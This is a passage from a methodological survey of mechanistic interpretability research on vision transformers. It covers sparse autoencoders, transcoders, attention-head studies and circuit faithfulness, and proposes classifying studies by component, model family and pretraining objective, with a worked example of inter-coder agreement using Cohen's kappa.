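The sample combines a starting list chosen by judgement with the results of two arXiv preprint searches in late 2026, both limited to work from 2025 onwards. The first search was for "mechanistic interpretability of vision transformers attention heads causal intervention" and the second for "sparse autoencoders vision transformer features DINOv2 CLIP supervised comparison". A third search, with no date limit, was for comparisons of ViTs by training objective, which are discussed separately below. Screening removed two general surveys and a brain-mapping study. The table also omits *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), because its title doesn't establish that it studies a ViT.

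The residual replacement model comes from the most extensive study in the sample. Its developers trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of three ViTs (a label-supervised model, CLIP and DINOv2) and annotated about 6,600 features by hand. Early features tend to respond to colours and lines, later ones to objects and their parts. One early feature detects L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fits inside a single patch, a limitation that a convolutional network wouldn't have in the same form.

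They then linked features in neighbouring layers to form circuits. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the score for the target class, G is the full model and ∅ is a circuit with no features. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, faithfulness was 94.1% for the ViT trained on labels, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP, against 27% to 30% for random features. Removing a circuit's features in one layer also reduced the activation of its later features by roughly 54% on average, so the links aren't only correlations. But the method averages over tokens and bypasses the attention blocks, so it can't show which head moved the information.

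Two studies examine MLP blocks with transcoders, which imitate what a block computes. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, predict the output of each block in CLIP's image encoder from sparse features of the same layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(j) = Σ z(i) · W(i→j), summed over layers i ≤ j.

Here z(i) holds the features from layer i, and W(i→j) converts them into a contribution to layer j. Because the prediction is a sum, each layer's share of it is measurable. For patch tokens, the layer's own features contribute most, while the class token draws on many earlier layers. Keeping only the four most important of the 12 layers' contributions recovered CLIP's original accuracy. The replacement works best in later layers, or when it covers only the class token, so it can't yet replace every MLP block.

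In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) study how CLIP and DINO encoders recognise abstract ideas such as "angry", which have no appearance of their own. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and traced transcoder features through the layers. Colours and simple shapes dominate the early layers, and features for concrete things, such as fire, appear before those for the abstract concept. Icons that contain written words are processed through a different route. Interventions on the intermediate features support the claim that the model uses them. Icons have little background, though, so the progression from concrete to abstract features might be harder to find in photographs.

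Three studies concern attention heads. Murphy penalized communication between patches and found that, under a strong penalty, only a small fraction of patches carry much information through the heads. His ViT averages its patches for classification instead of using a class token, so a finding about class tokens couldn't be tested on it. Żukowska and colleagues' circuits include MLP blocks as well as heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (2025) examines heads in fine-tuned models.

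Several SAE studies test whether the features are meaningful. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares CLIP with DINOv2 and edits features to check their effect. Changing features for bird markings changed the predicted species, and suppressing "sand" or "grass" removed that category from a segmentation without affecting the rest of the scene. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) looks for features that match broad object categories. Across all layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 features (about one in a thousand) matched a category almost perfectly, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors.

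In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the patch tokens of a standard ViT, DINOv2 and the image-text model SigLIP. A language model then read captions of the patches that activated a feature, described the feature, and used that description to predict how strongly other patches would activate it. The feature's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Standard measures, such as reconstruction error and sparsity, correlated neither with this score nor with one another. An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately may therefore still have features that people can't interpret.

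The other four studies are *Beyond Semantics* (2026), on SAE features in CLIP; *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), on ViTs that count objects; *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026); and *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which pairs three image encoders with language models. One of these encoders, I-JEPA, gets the code "masking" because it learns by predicting features of hidden image regions.

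The codes in the first six rows of the table come from the main text. The codes in the other seven rows come from a title or a short passage and are provisional. "Unclear" marks a value that couldn't be determined from the title or passage.

| Study | Component | Model family | Pretraining objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | Residual stream | Image-only, image-text | Labels, image-text, self-distillation + masking |
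| Chiaburu and colleagues | Residual stream (patch tokens) | Image-only, image-text | Labels, image-text, self-distillation + masking |
| Chatzoudis and colleagues | MLP blocks | Image-text | Image-text |
| Ding and colleagues | MLP blocks | Image-only, image-text | Image-text, self-distillation |
| Żukowska and colleagues | Attention heads, MLP blocks | Image-only, image-text | Labels, image-text |
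| Murphy | Attention heads | Image-only | Labels |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* | Attention heads | Unclear | Unclear |
| *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* | Unclear | Image-only, image-text | Image-text, self-distillation + masking |
| *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* | Unclear | Image-only, others unclear | Self-distillation + masking, others unclear |
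| *Beyond Semantics* | Unclear | Image-text | Image-text |
| *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* | Unclear | With a language model | Image-text, self-distillation + masking, masking |
| *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

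### Crowded and empty cells

Ten of the 13 studies include at least one model with a known pretraining objective. Eight of these include an image-text model, six include DINO or DINOv2, and four include a model trained on labels. None is known to include a masked autoencoder or a model trained by image-image contrast. No study is classified under patch embeddings or register tokens as its component.

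Part of this pattern comes from the wording of the search. The second query named sparse autoencoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and it returned five of the 13 studies. Without those five, six studies with known objectives remain. Five of the six include an image-text model, four include a model trained on labels, and three include DINO or DINOv2. Image-text models are still the most common, but models trained on labels become more common than the DINO family. A different query could easily have changed the order again.

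The empty cells are even weaker evidence. This sample isn't random, but even a random sample of ten studies would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including none on masked autoencoders if 5% of all ViT studies examined them. A random sample would need 59 studies to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

The table also lists no study of attention heads in DINO, but only because it starts in 2025. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) examined the heads of DINO and of a masked autoencoder. An empty cell is therefore a reason to search for that combination, including in older work.

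### What changes when the objective changes

Recording the pretraining objective takes effort that is worthwhile only if findings about ViTs depend on it. Walmer and colleagues compared six ViT-B/16 models, mostly on 5,000 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes. They also tested the frozen models on several tasks. For ImageNet classification, they labelled each picture using the 20 training images with the most similar class tokens. For keypoint matching, they marked a point, such as an ear, in one picture and used the patch tokens to find the same point in another. The table gives each model's best result, with the layer it came from in brackets.

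| Model | Objective | ImageNet accuracy | Keypoints matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | Labels | 83.8% (12) | 28.6% (9) |
| CLIP | Image-text contrast | 75.8% (12) | 30.7% (8) |
| DINO | Self-distillation | 76.1% (12) | 28.3% (9) |
| MoCo v3 | Image-image contrast | 71.6% (12) | 25.9% (9) |
| MAE | Masking | 45.2% (12) | 22.7% (11) |
| BEiT | Masking | 26.8% (8) | 24.1% (8) |

The attention heads also differ. In the later layers of DINO and MoCo, the class token attends mainly to the foreground object, while in those of the supervised ViT and CLIP it attends to a sparse, repeating pattern of patches with no apparent spatial meaning. MAE and BEiT have the most varied heads, probably because they were trained to reconstruct every part of the image. A heat map of late-layer attention could therefore look meaningless for CLIP even though the same method works well on DINO.

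Some findings hold for all six models. Each has heads that attend to a neighbouring patch in a fixed direction, for example the one directly above. Walmer and colleagues suggest that ViTs need such heads because, unlike convolutional networks, they have no built-in way to test whether two features are side by side. A survey could report this finding without separating models by pretraining objective, but only because the researchers tested models trained with several objectives.

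*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) makes a more controlled comparison, mainly between two ViT-B/16 models pretrained on the same ImageNet images without labels. MoCo v3 learned to match two altered views of the same image, while SimMIM learned to fill in masked patches.

One of their measures was attention distance, the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to. In the later layers, it was much longer in MoCo. They also measured how much a patch's attention depends on which patch it is:

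normalised information = I(q, k) / √(H(q) · H(k))

Here q is the patch that attends, k is the patch it attends to, I is the information they share, and H is the entropy of each. The value is zero if every patch has the same attention map. MoCo's later layers scored much lower than SimMIM's and produced maps with nearly the same object outline for different patches. In a further check, DINO behaved like MoCo, while BEiT and MAE behaved like SimMIM.

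Park and colleagues found that the later heads in MoCo largely duplicate one another. Removing one of them might therefore change little, and a researcher studying components could wrongly conclude that the head's function is unimportant. When they tested how well a linear classifier could separate the image classes at each layer, SimMIM did better in the early layers and MoCo in the later ones. A study limited to the last layer would therefore suit MoCo better than SimMIM, whose last layers seem to work partly as a decoder.

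They also trained a model on both tasks at once, with the loss

L = (1 − λ) · L_masking + λ · L_contrast.

With λ = 0.2, attention resembled SimMIM's in the early layers and MoCo's in the later layers. Such combined models outperformed both SimMIM and MoCo, with a linear classifier and after fine-tuning. A single code for this model would be wrong for half of its layers, which supports joining the two codes with a plus sign.

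These two studies support classifying by pretraining objective, but they also show that the categories are coarse. MAE and BEiT both count as "masking", yet their ImageNet accuracies differ by 18 percentage points. CLIP and DINO have almost the same accuracy despite their different objectives. BEiT reconstructs the image within the ViT itself, whereas MAE has a separate decoder, and Walmer and colleagues attribute BEiT's weak last layers to this difference. They also group the models differently, placing CLIP with the supervised ViT, because captions act as labels, and DINO with MoCo. Either grouping is defensible, so survey writers have to state which one they use. They should also include *Objectives Matter* (2023), another comparison of self-supervised objectives.

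### Objective, data and family vary together

Most comparisons of objectives use models trained by other people, which differ in more than the objective. CLIP was trained on captioned images, whereas the supervised ViT in *Teaching Matters* was trained on a large set of labelled images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, the dataset used to test accuracy. The supervised model's lead of about eight points over CLIP and DINO therefore comes partly from training to recognise the classes in the test. DINOv2 adds a masking term to DINO's objective, but it also uses a much larger dataset and slightly smaller patches.

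The same problem affects the 2025 and 2026 studies. Circuits in the residual replacement model were more faithful for the ViT trained on labels than for DINOv2 or CLIP. The labels may not be the reason, because the three models learned from different data, and DINOv2 has no class scores of its own, so its result also depends on an added classifier. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, an image activated about five visual features on average in CLIP, eight in I-JEPA and nine in DINOv2. Training on captions might explain CLIP's lower count by encouraging a simpler summary of the image, but differences in data or architecture could also explain it.

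Park and colleagues avoid most of this by keeping the images and architecture the same. Their design would need a new training run for every objective, which few interpretability researchers can afford for large models. It would also be hard to extend to CLIP, because image-text training requires captions.

Model family and pretraining objective also overlap. Every image-text encoder in the table learned by image-text contrast, so the objective code adds no information for those models. Family no longer predicts objective when researchers connect DINOv2 or I-JEPA to a language model, since neither encoder learned from text. If such combinations stayed rare, a survey could reasonably merge the two into one column.

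### Agreement between two coders

Rules are useful only if different people apply them in the same way. A survey team can test this by having two people code the same papers independently and calculating Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 20 papers examines an attention head, and they agree on 16, or 80%. Each answers "yes" for half of the papers, so by chance both would say "yes" 25% of the time and both would say "no" another 25%, for 50% agreement. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the coders achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance.

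The correction matters most when one answer is very common. If each coder answered "yes" for 18 of the 20 papers, they would agree by chance 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. The same 16 matches would then give a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. This could happen in a column where nearly every paper studies CLIP.

Because a paper can have several values on one axis, the coders should calculate kappa for each value separately, as a yes-or-no question. They should also discuss the papers they disagreed on to find where the rules are vague. They are likely to disagree on Chiaburu and colleagues' study. One coder might enter "residual stream" because patch tokens are part of it, and another might ask for a separate value for them. Only one coder has coded the 13 studies above, so the reliability of their codes is unknown.

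### What the scheme leaves out

Classifying studies by these three axes leaves out their methods. Chatzoudis et al. and Ding et al. are both classified under "MLP blocks" and "image-text", but Chatzoudis et al. let features from earlier layers contribute directly to later ones, while Ding et al. use a separate transcoder for each block. The table also doesn't help readers who want to learn about SAEs, because no column shows which studies used them.

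The three axes also don't record strength of evidence. Murphy and Żukowska and colleagues both study attention heads in models trained on labels. Murphy's results come from a ViT with an unusual training penalty, whereas Żukowska and colleagues' circuits come from ordinary models and are supported by patching. The codes would be much the same if either study had only described attention patterns. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* distinguishes information that a probe can find from information that the model uses, and the axes don't capture this distinction.

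Third, the codes omit the task. Counting objects, recognising icons and naming bird species may depend on different parts of the same model, so two studies with the same codes can reach different conclusions without contradicting each other.

Adding columns for all of these would make the scheme more like the long lists that Speith warns about. Evidence is the best candidate for a fourth column, because a reader can often guess the method and the task from a paper's title, but not whether the researchers changed anything inside the model.
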